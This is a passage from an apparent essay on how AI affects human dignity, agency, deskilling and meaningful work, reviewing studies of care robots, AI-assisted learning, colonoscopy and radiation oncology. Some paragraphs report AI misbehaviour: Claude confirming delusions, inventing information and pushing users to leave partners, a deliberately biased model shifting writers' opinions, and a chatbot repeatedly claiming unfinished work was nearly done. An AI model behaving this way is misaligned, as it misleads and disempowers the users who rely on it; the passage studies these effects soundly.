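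**A future AI might be a moral agent**, in which case the fourth premise would fail. Susienka sees no reason to expect AI systems to become capable of self-reflection and recognition, and adds that even a system with these capacities would lack the obligations that people have to one another. This second reply is weaker than it looks, because a judge has usually never met the defendant before the trial, and her duties to him come with the office. If an AI had these capacities, a community could presumably appoint it and attach the same duties.

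*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a status that communities confer, and dignity as the especially weighty recognition respect owed to persons. This view would make it easier to count AI systems as persons, but it fits badly with the idea that nobody can lose their dignity, since a community might also withdraw the status. Even a morally capable AI judge would not share a defendant's vulnerability to prison, illness and old age. It is unclear whether that should disqualify it from judging, and Susienka's argument doesn't settle the question.

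### A right to a human decision

Susienka concludes that people have a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and lists Huq among the supporters of such a right, but Huq argues against making it a general right. Huq reasons that people choose the data and goals of every machine-learning system, so a right to some human involvement would be empty. A meaningful right would have to require a person to look at the case after the machine has classified it. Huq considers accuracy, the individual's wish to take part, the state's duty to give reasons and wider social effects as justifications for such a right, and finds each insufficient.

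Huq's strongest argument is that human review can make decisions worse. The US federal sentencing guidelines worked like a simple algorithm until 2005, when the Supreme Court ruled that they did not bind judges. Sentencing differences between judges then increased sharply and in some places almost doubled. A reviewer may correct some of a machine's errors but also introduce new ones.

Huq takes the hardest case for his view from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, failed an automated background check and lost her chance of federal housing assistance. The error was found only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies that we should ask whether the system as a whole is flawed, and that audits and better design would help more people than individual reviews. He proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning at least that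 the system has sound training data and meets common standards of performance. This is good advice for an agency choosing software, but it offers little to a person in Taylor's position, who needs someone to correct her record quickly.

Huq also accepts that machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element, which brings him closer to Susienka than his conclusion suggests. Part of the agency's decision is a prediction, such as how likely an applicant is to fall. But the agency also has to decide how much one applicant's fear of the bath should count against another's loneliness, and past data can't settle that. By Huq's own standard, people would have to make that judgment, though software could supply the prediction.

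Tasioulas defends the value of human judges without claiming that it always wins. He begins with two doctors in Plato's *Laws*. The doctor who treats slaves prescribes by trial and error and explains nothing, while the doctor who treats free citizens discusses the illness with his patient and prescribes only with consent. Tasioulas compares machine learning to the slaves' doctor and identifies three things that a court could lose even if its decisions matched the law:

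- **Explainability.** Litigants need reasons that justify the decision and that actually produced it. One image classifier told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the picture, so it was often right for a bad reason. A justification that a second system writes afterwards does not solve this problem.
- **Answerability.** A human judge commits to a decision and can take responsibility for it. Tasioulas thinks this has value even to a litigant who strongly disagrees with the result.
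- **Reciprocity.** In a trial, the defendant reasons about the law and the judge reasons back, each recognising the other as someone who can do so.

Explainability is the most likely of these to improve with better technology, and Tasioulas notes that older rule-based systems already do better on it. Huq would add that human reasoning is often just as opaque, and courts and officials make many decisions without giving reasons. Answerability and reciprocity are harder to engineer because they depend on what the judge is. They resemble what Susienka means by bearing the moral weight, though Tasioulas connects them to respect for people's ability to reason and relies less on compassion.

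Tasioulas and Susienka disagree about doctors. Tasioulas's earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), suggests that accuracy may be all that matters in diagnosing cancer, and that patients may not care whether a person or a machine makes the diagnosis. Susienka groups doctors with judges. Both can be right about different parts of a doctor's work. Reading a scan establishes a fact about a tumour, and a patient has little reason to prefer a more caring but less accurate reader. Deciding whether to continue treatment, and telling the patient what was decided, concerns how she will spend the rest of her life. Recognition respect applies mainly to this second part of the work.

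Supporters of a right to a human decision now tend to propose a limited one. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI (2024) suggests that such a right could forbid machines from making certain decisions, or let people opt out or appeal. For the care agency, an opt-out fits the moral argument best, because it leaves the embarrassed applicant free to choose the software. But it does little good if choosing a person means waiting six more weeks. An appeal would at least give someone in Catherine Taylor's position a person to talk to.

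European data protection law already gives people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes in *The Right to a Human Decision* that this right has failed in all its aims, including protecting dignity, and calls for other legal mechanisms to foster human agency. A legal right can fail in practice even if the moral claim behind it is sound, and the Nevada plan suggests one way this could happen.

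### Being washed by a machine

Susienka's argument applies less to physical care, such as washing someone, than to decisions to refuse care. Refusing someone care means judging what she needs, and she can reasonably ask who made that judgment. Washing her involves no such judgment, but dignity still matters a great deal, because people are easy to humiliate when they are naked and dependent in front of someone else.

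In *Robots and human dignity* (2014), the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey examines care robots for older people. She observes that people often invoke dignity when discussing elder care but use the word in contradictory ways. Some writers respond by separating the dignity inherent in every human life from other kinds that a person can have more or less of. Sharkey instead uses the capability approach, because it describes a life worthy of dignity more tangibly and can serve as a framework for assessing robots.

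This approach has the advantage of directing attention to what a particular robot does for a particular person. A lifting machine that lets a man get out of bed when he likes gives him back some control over his day. The same machine could reduce his capabilities if the agency used it to justify cancelling his only visit. Asking whether robots in general are dignified would miss this difference.

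A client may prefer to have a machine wash her rather than a stranger. Her standing is the same either way. A machine can't treat her disrespectfully by sneering, gossiping or sighing to hurry her, and she may feel no shame because nobody is looking. *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use* (2021) defines social dignity as perceived dignity that changes with a person's experiences of other people, and argues on similar grounds that a robot may be more dignifying than a human carer for private hygiene.

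The answer is more mixed under the capability approach. The machine could protect her bodily integrity and let her wash at ten at night if she wanted to. But the morning wash may have been the only time in the day when anyone touched her or might notice a bruise. The agency could replace much of this by keeping a visit in which the carer sits and talks with her once she is dressed. If it uses the machine to save the cost of the visit, she loses company in exchange for privacy, a trade she may never have agreed to.

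In *Robots in aged care*, Robert Sparrow accepts that there is a case for robots where the people receiving care have chosen them. But he warns that putting too much emphasis on such choices may help to bring about a future in which robots provide the care whether or not people have chosen them. Older people would then lose valuable social recognition, and other people's design choices would determine their options.

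This matters here because the client said that she preferred a machine to a *stranger*. Strangers wash her because the planning software sends whichever carer is nearest. She might feel differently about a woman who had washed her every week for two years. The agency should therefore let her choose among the machine, a changing rota of carers, and one regular carer. If she still wants the machine, the agency should provide it. Insisting on a human carer for the sake of her dignity would override her judgment about her own body, which is fairly clearly disrespectful.

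Some clients can't make that choice. Paro, a robot that looks like a baby seal and responds to stroking, is a therapeutic device used particularly with people who have dementia. Sharkey and Wood, in *The Paro seal robot*, consider claims that it improves health and well-being alongside objections that it deceives and infantilises vulnerable people. A woman who strokes the seal and smiles is evidently getting something from it, which counts in its favour under the capability approach. She may still be infantilised, however, because people can treat someone as a child without her noticing. Staff have a good answer to that objection if they give her the seal because she enjoys it and still speak to her as an adult, but not if they hand it over to keep her quiet, even if she is just as happy.

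## Agency and the skills it depends on

Dignity depends largely on how other people treat someone. Agency, the capacity to form aims, decide and act on them effectively, depends more on what she can do herself. It is easy to confuse with autonomy (deciding and acting on values and reasons of one's own), control (being able to steer or stop a process) and skill (a learned ability to do something well). These usually come together, but each can exist with little or nothing of the others:

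- **Agency.** A son decides to appeal for more hours of care for his mother, has an AI assistant write and send the appeal, and wins. He couldn't have written it himself and had no say in its contents once he pressed the button. If the assistant talked him into appealing by playing on his guilt, he wasn't autonomous either.
- **Autonomy.** A client who can barely move or speak has decided, for her own reasons, that she wants to stay at home. She can do almost nothing to bring it about.
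- **Control.** A temporary clerk can block any score that the agency's software produces. He has never assessed anyone, has no aim beyond finishing the day's list, and blocks whatever his manager tells him to.
- **Skill.** A carer knows how to calm a client who panics in the bath. The schedule leaves no time for it, she can't change the schedule, and she has worked to the clock for so long that she no longer tries.

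The son's case is the important one for AI because when a tool supplies the means of acting, a person's agency can grow while their skill stays the same or shrinks.

### Involved but not in charge

van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Design for Human Autonomy*, a white paper from Delft University of Technology, describe three conceptions of autonomy. Autonomy as agency is a fact about people: they can make intentional decisions and control their own actions. Autonomy as freedom is a political demand that people be able to choose without outside interference. Autonomy as responsibility is a moral demand that they be able to give reasons for their choices. A carer who signs a note that software drafted has decided to sign it, and nobody forced her. But if the client's daughter asks why the note calls her mother "settled", the carer may have no reason to give. She is autonomous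 in the first two senses and falls short in the third.

The white paper also warns designers against assuming that autonomy means the same thing everywhere. Many aids, for instance, help disabled people live as much like non-disabled people as possible, which may not be what they want. A harder case is the brain implant that turns electrical signals into synthetic speech. Adding a predictive language model makes the speech faster, but the model may finish a sentence in a way the speaker did not intend. Someone who could not speak before gains a great deal of agency from the device, but may still want to disown some of the speech it produces.

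People can also lose autonomy while they remain involved in every decision. In *Autonomy by Design* (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2025), Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez argue that this can happen to professionals who use AI output as one input to their own judgment. They divide autonomy into competence and authenticity, and consider it within a single field, such as diagnosis, because a doctor could lose autonomy there and keep it in the rest of her life.

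Competence can fail immediately, because users often can't tell when an AI system is wrong. Radiologists learn how an MRI scanner fails, and they pause the scan if the patient stops holding his breath. AI systems rarely provide such recognizable signs of failure, and their wrong answers can be worded as confidently as their right ones. Users then don't know whether to rely on an answer or check it, so they can't reliably tell whether their decisions serve their own aims. Competence can also decline over years. Buijsman and colleagues cite financial professionals who reported knowing less about their customers, and less about how to work unaided, as they relied more on AI.

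People's values may shift without their noticing, which threatens their authenticity. In an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and others, participants wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model that the researchers had biased toward one answer. Participants tended to write in support of that answer and to express the same opinion in a survey afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it contradicted that view. Buijsman and colleagues argue that people cannot endorse or reject a change they are unaware of, and that a changed value is harder to repair than a lost competence because the person no longer has a reliable standard for detecting the problem.

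The argument about competence is the stronger of the two. The opinion survey came straight after the writing task, so it can't show whether the shift lasted, let alone whether many small shifts add up. People also absorb many values from parents and colleagues without noticing, and we don't usually call all of those inauthentic. Buijsman and colleagues require only that a person be able in principle to become aware of the change, which participants could have done if told about the bias. Still, the model influenced participants even though they wrote their own posts and could reject any suggestion.

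### Performance once the help is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides the most careful measurements of how AI help affects people's own abilities. It reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States. One group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5, an OpenAI model, in a sidebar, and a control group did the same problems without it. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get a correct answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone has stopped trying.

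| Experiment | People analysed | Share solved alone: AI group / controls | Share skipped: AI group / controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 0.57 / 0.74 | 0.20 / 0.11 |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.10 / 0.07 (not significant) |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 0.76 / 0.89 | 0.08 / 0.01 |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people in the AI group could meet that threshold by copying answers. They dropped 43 of the 163 controls and only 6 of the 191 AI users, which left more weak participants in the AI group. For the second experiment, they based exclusions on a short pretest that everyone took without help. They also gave the controls a sidebar of worked solutions to the pretest and later removed it, so that both groups lost something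 from the screen. The gap in solving shrank to six percentage points, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

What people asked the assistant for seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification and 89% for the few who said they had not used it. Those who asked for answers also skipped 13% of the problems, compared with 5% for those who asked for hints. All these groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task, which three easy pretest problems would not necessarily reveal.

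Participants attempted the final problems immediately after losing the assistant, so nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day. The controls had also just practised on their own, while many AI users had not. Trattner (2026) points out in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, a framework for studying such effects, that doing worse than people who practised is not the same as getting worse. Participants who asked the AI for answers did score below their own pretest while controls held steady, but irritation at losing the assistant may explain part of that, since losing three old solutions is hardly comparable to losing an assistant that can answer every problem.

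Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up. Working alone may feel slower and harder after a machine has solved problems in seconds, and people who don't struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. If either explanation is right, AI help affects agency directly, because someone who can do a task but no longer expects to succeed at it often won't start.

### Skills never acquired and skills lost

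Deskilling means losing a skill, or failing to acquire it, because a machine does the work that would have exercised it. Anthropic describes a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin (2026) that tested the second kind. In it, 52 mostly junior software engineers had to write two features using Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them knew. Some had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. This group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance, and then averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had just done, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand.

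The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill engineers most need to check code written by AI. The engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them, and Anthropic suspects that this is how they learned. Among the AI users, seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, while four who left all the coding to the assistant averaged 39%. These groups are far too small to establish that the way of asking made the difference. Another limitation is that the quiz came minutes after the task. But the set-up was realistic in that participants knew about the quiz and were told to work as fast as they could, much like junior staff who are supposed to learn while meeting a deadline.

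The best-known evidence that experienced professionals can also lose skill after AI is introduced comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that flags adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, but doctors still did some examinations without it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), the researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the system arrived with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

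A fall of six points is large enough to matter to patients, but the plausible range runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the study was observational. The review notes that a change in the mix of patients, the season or some other trend could explain the fall. It is also unclear whether the doctors lost a skill. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) reports that they had each done at least 2,000 colonoscopies, so they seem unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that doctors used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. That would resemble the giving up that Liu and colleagues observed, and might be easier to reverse than forgetting.

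A Norwegian trial supports this more hopeful reading. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Among less experienced doctors, this share was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors, the before and after rates were practically the same. For experienced doctors, the three rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%, with no significant change.

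The two colonoscopy studies don't contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may therefore fade once the AI is removed. That would be little help to a hospital that keeps the system and needs its doctors to cope when it is down. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest decline, because some of the less experienced doctors did as few as 14 examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors may never have relied on AI much, since it had not improved their results either. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that more research is needed to confirm the effect.

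Other researchers have also looked for a decline and not found one. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall after their hospital introduced it, though the doctors may have been improving anyway. Trattner cites a 2024 experiment by Karny and others on a decision-making task, in which AI help improved results while it lasted and made no detectable difference afterwards.

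Long-term evidence is scarce, but it looks worse. Trattner summarises a working paper by Strömberg and others that tracked 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students took up AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell, though this estimate depends on assumptions about how early and late adopters differed. Scientific American describes a group of accountants who had used non-AI automation software for more than a decade. When their firm stopped using it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The evidence of deskilling is therefore strongest for people who are still learning and people who stop practising for years. It remains unsettled whether experts lose skill if they keep doing part of the work by hand.

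### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has extended the worry to ethics. In Vallor's view, people who mean well also need moral skills to act well, such as noticing what matters in a situation, judging what it calls for and responding in the right way. Following Aristotle, Vallor holds that people acquire these skills much as they learn a craft, by practising on real cases. A machine that takes over those cases can therefore cause "moral deskilling", even if it handles each one well. Vallor also allows that technology could improve moral skills by giving people more or better practice.

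People can lose the skills they need to act on a value while still holding it. After five years of forwarding scores, an assessor at the home-care agency may care about frightened applicants as much as ever. But when she meets one, she may not notice the fear, or may not know how to ask about it. Her replacement, who has never made a home visit, may not know to look for it.

The idea is plausible, but direct evidence is hard to find. Researchers would have to test people's moral judgment, let some of them delegate it for months, and then test everyone again. They would also need to agree on what good moral judgment is, whereas a laboratory can confirm whether a growth was an adenoma. The colonoscopy findings are a loose parallel at best, because they concern the skill of noticing growths, not moral judgment.

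Researchers have measured how often people ask an AI to make moral judgments for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered in a given situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically hers or her actions don't fit her values. Since a transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, for example when a user hands a moral question or a personal decision to the AI.

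Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Milder cases were much more common in conversations about personal matters. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Some users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong, and Claude told them that a partner was "toxic" or "narcissistic" and that they should leave. Others had it script whole courtships, including how many hours to wait before replying, and users rarely pushed back.

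Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.018% of conversations, users had acted on Claude's words in a way that did not fit their values. Typically they had sent a message it drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case in which a user's value judgment had clearly become distorted, but they could only have detected one if the user had noticed the distortion and said so in the same conversation.

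These figures are approximate because Claude did the rating. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. More importantly, the study does not measure moral skill. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to a person in a situation, regardless of the abilities she retains, and they did not follow users from one conversation to the next. Someone who asks Claude to judge her boyfriend might have asked her sister last year, and might judge the next boyfriend well by herself. The study shows that some people now delegate the kind of judgment that Vallor thinks they need to practise, but whether they get worse at it is unknown.

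### Feeling more capable

Many people who use AI every day say it has given them more agency. For the Google-funded study *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, mostly in their homes and offices. Users described gains in getting tasks done, thinking clearly, handling emotions, dealing with other people and, less often, finding their way through institutions. One man fixed a door after a chatbot identified a part from a photograph. A father in Singapore learned enough about autism to judge whether the clinicians treating his son were competent.

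These feelings mattered more to users than the chatbot's reliability. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors, and it assured her several times that the work was nearly done. It failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she credited it with helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. People with unstable lives and little support reported the largest gains, while some who already felt secure and capable reported none.

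The interviews show how AI fits into people's lives, which an experiment with fractions can't, but they are weak evidence that agency increased. All the main participants were daily users, and most people who got nothing out of a chatbot would have stopped using it. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory or consist of confidence without new ability.

People's sense of agency could differ from their actual agency, partly because it is hard to tell who contributed what when a person and a machine produce something together. An engineer who submits working code written with an AI assistant has some reason to feel competent. If she isn't, she finds out only when the code breaks and she has to fix it alone. People who always have an assistant available may never face that test.

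Chatbots also reassure people. A young musician told Beacock and colleagues that AI reminded her of her good qualities and seemed "invested in my growth". Such encouragement can increase actual agency, since people who expect to succeed try more things, but it can also raise confidence in a false belief. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them also gave above-average ratings. Ratings fell below average only in cases where users tended to express regret. Approval therefore seems to depend on whether people have noticed the harm, which makes it a poor measure of their agency.

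A person can also become more capable in her private life while her influence on the wider world stays the same or declines. A German actor in the interviews described "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society, and few participants thought that using AI gave them any say over the labour market, the government or the technology.

People can also underestimate their own abilities. One woman kept asking ChatGPT to revise her work emails, then blamed herself for the wasted time and concluded that whatever it wrote was better than anything she could write. Her belief may have been false, but it would still reduce her agency if it stopped her from writing. Asking someone whether her agency has grown is therefore not enough. Researchers also need to know what she has managed to do with the tool, what she can do without it, and whether she still wants the results some months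 later.

### The objection from calculators

A sceptic can accept all the evidence of lost skill and still deny that the loss matters. Calculators made people worse at mental arithmetic, and hardly anyone minds. On this view, testing people without AI is a poor way to measure their ability, because they will normally have AI when they work.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a deeper version of this objection in their 1998 essay "The Extended Mind". They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook that he always carries. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so Clark and Chalmers argued that it is part of his mind. If they are right, it makes no sense to take the notebook away to test what he "really" remembers. An AI assistant could likewise be part of its user's mind, in which case the 50% quiz score measures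 what an engineer can do without part of their mind.

The comparison works for some uses of AI and fails for others. Otto's notebook is always there and contains only what he chose to write down, whereas an AI assistant depends on a company that can change it, charge more for it or withdraw it, and produces statements the user has never considered. The extended-mind view also makes some worries about AI more serious. If the assistant is part of someone's mind, a company that adjusts the assistant's opinions is altering how that person thinks, and most people would want stricter control over that than over a software update.

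Buijsman and colleagues accept that calculators did little harm, and that a programmer who can no longer code alone may be better off if she achieves more with AI. But they say calculators are far more reliable than AI systems, and their serious failures are easier to spot. They add that schools keep calculators away from children who are learning arithmetic, because it teaches a general feel for numbers that they need later. Liu and colleagues make the same point about fractions, which students need in order to learn algebra. Sharma and colleagues give another example of a harmless loss: people who have GPS no longer need to navigate by the stars. In their view, losing a skill disempowers someone only if she needs it to perceive the world accurately, to judge what matters to her or to act on that judgment.

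These arguments suggest four reasons to protect a skill. People may need it to check the machine's work, as engineers do when they look for errors in code. They may need it when the machine is unavailable, as the Polish doctors did on days without AI. They may need it to learn something else. Or the skill may be part of deciding what to aim for, as Vallor's moral skills are. This last reason would hold even if the machine were perfectly reliable and always available, because someone who can't judge what is worth wanting can't tell whether the machine is serving her.

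At the home-care agency, little is lost if carers forget how to plan the order of visits, as long as a few people in the office can take over when the software fails. But carers who lose the habit of thinking back over a visit can't catch mistakes in an AI-drafted note. The agency could preserve this habit by having each carer write some of her notes unaided.

How many people need to keep a skill depends on why it matters. A handful of expert assessors may be enough to audit the scoring software. But every carer needs to be able to notice when a client is frightened, because that skill is useful only to the person in the room with her.

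## Work as a source of standing and meaning

A carer who can calm a frightened client in the bath takes pride in that skill, and newer colleagues ask her how she does it. If automation wears the skill away, she loses that pride and her standing among colleagues, even if no client comes to harm and her pay stays the same.

Work can provide at least five goods besides money. The table shows what each might mean for a carer at the home-care agency, and how automation could reduce or increase it.

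| Good | What the carer has now | Automation could reduce it | Automation could add to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of skill | She notices when a client is unsteady | A device watches the client and she answers its alerts | Software shows her warning signs she hadn't known about |
| Achievement | She got a man walking again after his stroke | An app plans his exercises and she reads them out | With the app, she helps people she couldn't have helped alone |
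| Contribution | Clients live better because she comes | She spends her days charging and cleaning devices | She drives less and sees more people |
| Recognition | Families and colleagues know she is good | The office credits the software | A record of her decisions shows what she added |
| A say over her day | She swaps two visits after a client's bad night | The schedule fixes every visit | The software offers three schedules and she picks one |

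A job can supply some sources of meaning and lack others. *The Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence (AI) For Meaningful Work* (Bankins and Formosa, 2023) cites research on NASA, where leaders described the agency's goals so well that staff could connect mopping a floor with putting a man on the moon. A cleaner there had a strong sense of contribution but probably little say over how they spent the day.

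For Bankins and Formosa, work is meaningful only when the worker finds it personally significant and it is actually worthwhile. A manager therefore can't make clicking "approve" meaningful just by persuading assessors that it is vital, because this changes how they feel about the work without making it more worthwhile.

Bankins and Formosa argue that the effect of AI on work depends largely on what people do once it is introduced. AI may take over some of their tasks and leave them with better or worse ones. It may help them do their existing work better. Or they may tend the machine, which can be interesting (training a system, or explaining its results to others) or dull (labelling data and checking output, often for low pay).

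Even an interesting job overseeing automation can feel less meaningful than the work it replaces. Bankins and Formosa describe metro drivers who moved into managing driverless trains. Their duties became broader, but the work felt less significant because they were no longer directly responsible for passengers' safety. An assessor who stops visiting applicants and starts overseeing the scoring software might feel the same, since her decisions would affect more people but none of them would know her.

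### The achievement gap

In 2016 Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at the board game Go, lost 4–1 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo. He retired three years later, saying that even as the number one player he would not be at the top. *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (Danaher and Nyholm, 2020) begins with his story. An achievement gap opens when a machine does the part of the work for which a person would have deserved credit. It mirrors the better-known "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm and nobody is clearly to blame.

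Danaher and Nyholm judge an achievement by four things:

- **The value of the result.** Other things being equal, a more valuable result is a greater achievement.
- **The person's causal contribution.** It must be significant and more than luck, which is why a lottery winner hasn't achieved their wealth.
- **The cost of the person's commitment**, including effort, time and training.
- **Voluntariness.** Something done freely usually earns more credit, although a person forced to run a marathon at gunpoint has still achieved something.

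Automation threatens the first three. People who maintain the machines contribute only indirectly, like a touring musician's road crew. People who follow a machine's instructions, such as warehouse workers walking a route that an algorithm generated, no longer plan their own work. People who direct machines keep the most, but these jobs are scarce. Even they lose credit when a system finds its own methods. For example, AlphaGo's designers did not think of its winning moves.

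This argument is persuasive about the warehouse but less so about care. Danaher and Nyholm say that people who follow orders do less valuable work because they lose independence and creativity. But independence describes how someone works, and the result may be worth just as much without it. If a carer follows an app's exercise plan and her client walks again, his walking is as valuable as if she had devised the plan herself. But she has less say in the plan and earns less of the credit. Her employer could give some of that back by letting her change the exercises.

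Lee Sedol's case is also unusual because the point of competing in a championship is to be the best. A carer can do something worthwhile for her client without outdoing every possible machine.

*Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply to the paper, accepts the general worry about automation but objects that talk of "gaps" rests on conceptual ambiguities. In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter (2024) separates a weak claim, that automation may cause achievement gaps, from a strong one, that it may reduce the possibilities for achievement on balance. The weak claim is easy to accept, and the metro drivers may be an example of such a gap. Establishing the strong claim would also require counting the achievements that AI makes possible, such as a door repair that one user completed with a chatbot's help.

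Danaher and Nyholm suggest four responses, and see problems with most of them. Employers could offer more of the other goods of work, such as autonomy and good company, but these may mean little if the job is stapling paper. They could keep a human touch, for example by having workers carve their own designs on machine-made furniture, if customers want it. People could learn to take pride in what a team achieves, although this works only if their own part feels essential. Or they could look for achievement outside work.

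Evidence from industrial robots supports part of the worry. TechRadar's *Industrial robots make work less meaningful for real people* reports on research that used surveys from 14 industries in 20 European countries between 2005 and 2021 and found that robots were making jobs feel less meaningful. *Job well robotized*, a study of people who work with robots, found that higher satisfaction and meaningfulness were mostly associated with more varied tasks. If variety is what matters, employers can give workers more varied tasks without removing the robots. But neither study is about AI that drafts, plans and recommends.

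### A year of AI in a cancer service

Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed radiation oncology professionals at a five-site North American hospital system through their first year with a commercial AI tool. The tool, which the researchers call RadPlan, drafted plans for delivering enough radiation to a tumour while sparing healthy tissue. Clinicians then reviewed and adjusted the drafts.

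The study involved 42 people: 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, 7 dosimetrists (who design treatment plans) and 8 administrators. Over the year, the researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which clinicians thought aloud as they worked.

The tool was a success by the hospital's usual measures. Planning became 15% faster, the plans were slightly better and staff reported more confidence. But after a few months, some clinicians became uneasy. "My intuition is rusting," said a senior oncologist, who less often sensed at once that something was wrong with a complex plan. The researchers watched a dosimetrist who had normally drawn up three or four candidate plans by hand stop at one or two after seeing the AI's version. Her work stayed within acceptable limits, so the hospital's measures did not reflect the change, and one administrator asked what exactly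 the problem was if everything looked good.

By the ninth month, at least three of the dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without AI during a workshop, they managed it but took longer than they used to.

Clinicians at first called RadPlan a "teammate" or an "assistant", but later worried about becoming "AI babysitters" or "bystanders in their own practice". Ehsan and colleagues report that the clinicians feared their expertise would no longer count for much in their jobs, not that they would lose those jobs.

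Some found their own remedies. One person made at least one plan a week without the AI. A physicist started a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted what RadPlan would produce, and the closest guess won a free coffee.

When clinicians asked for help judging how far to rely on the tool, the researchers added a display showing who else had acted on a plan, what they had done, when and why. The display could reveal facts missing from the AI's data, such as a foreign patient's visa that limited treatment options. Only clinicians could see the records, the hospital kept them separate from its performance measures, and people could hide their names.

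Clinicians said that watching colleagues overrule the AI made them less inclined to accept its plans automatically. Displaying these corrections also gave clinicians recognition. One physicist enjoyed seeing peers fix the AI's mistakes because "it also reassures me that I am still needed." An ordinary record of approvals would not have shown this work.

Ehsan and colleagues then worked with the clinicians on a broader framework, which has three steps:

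1. **Sense** the early signs that people are relying on the AI too much, such as instant approvals or plans with no reasons attached.
2. **Contain** the problem when a sign appears, for instance by having a colleague review the case with the AI switched off.
3. **Recover** the skill through regular practice by hand, using some of the time the AI has saved.

The framework divides responsibility for this among workers, the people who build the tools and the organisation. A clinician might track how often she approves the AI's suggestions instantly, a designer might make the system show where its output is uncertain, and the hospital might guarantee that nobody is penalised for overruling the AI.

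The study is much better evidence about meaning than about skill. It had no control group, so a heavier caseload or a change of staff could explain some of what people noticed. Apart from the informal exercise, its evidence of skill loss is mainly clinicians' self-reports and researchers' observations, whereas the colonoscopy studies counted the growths that doctors found. But a person's own account is the right place to start when asking whether she feels like a bystander at work.

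The clinicians also had an interest in showing that the hospital needed them. One oncologist said that in one month the team had caught 23 breaches of dose limits that the AI missed, and staff used the display's records to fend off a staffing cut. Their accounts may still be true, but a record designed to give people recognition may also be used as evidence in a dispute about jobs, and that may affect what they write in it.

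The framework has been tested only lightly. Seven health professionals who were new to the study and ten people from software teams applied it to scenarios they had devised themselves. They found it useful for putting their worries into words, but the benefits they described were hypothetical, and nobody has yet shown that the framework preserves skills.

### Which tasks people would give up

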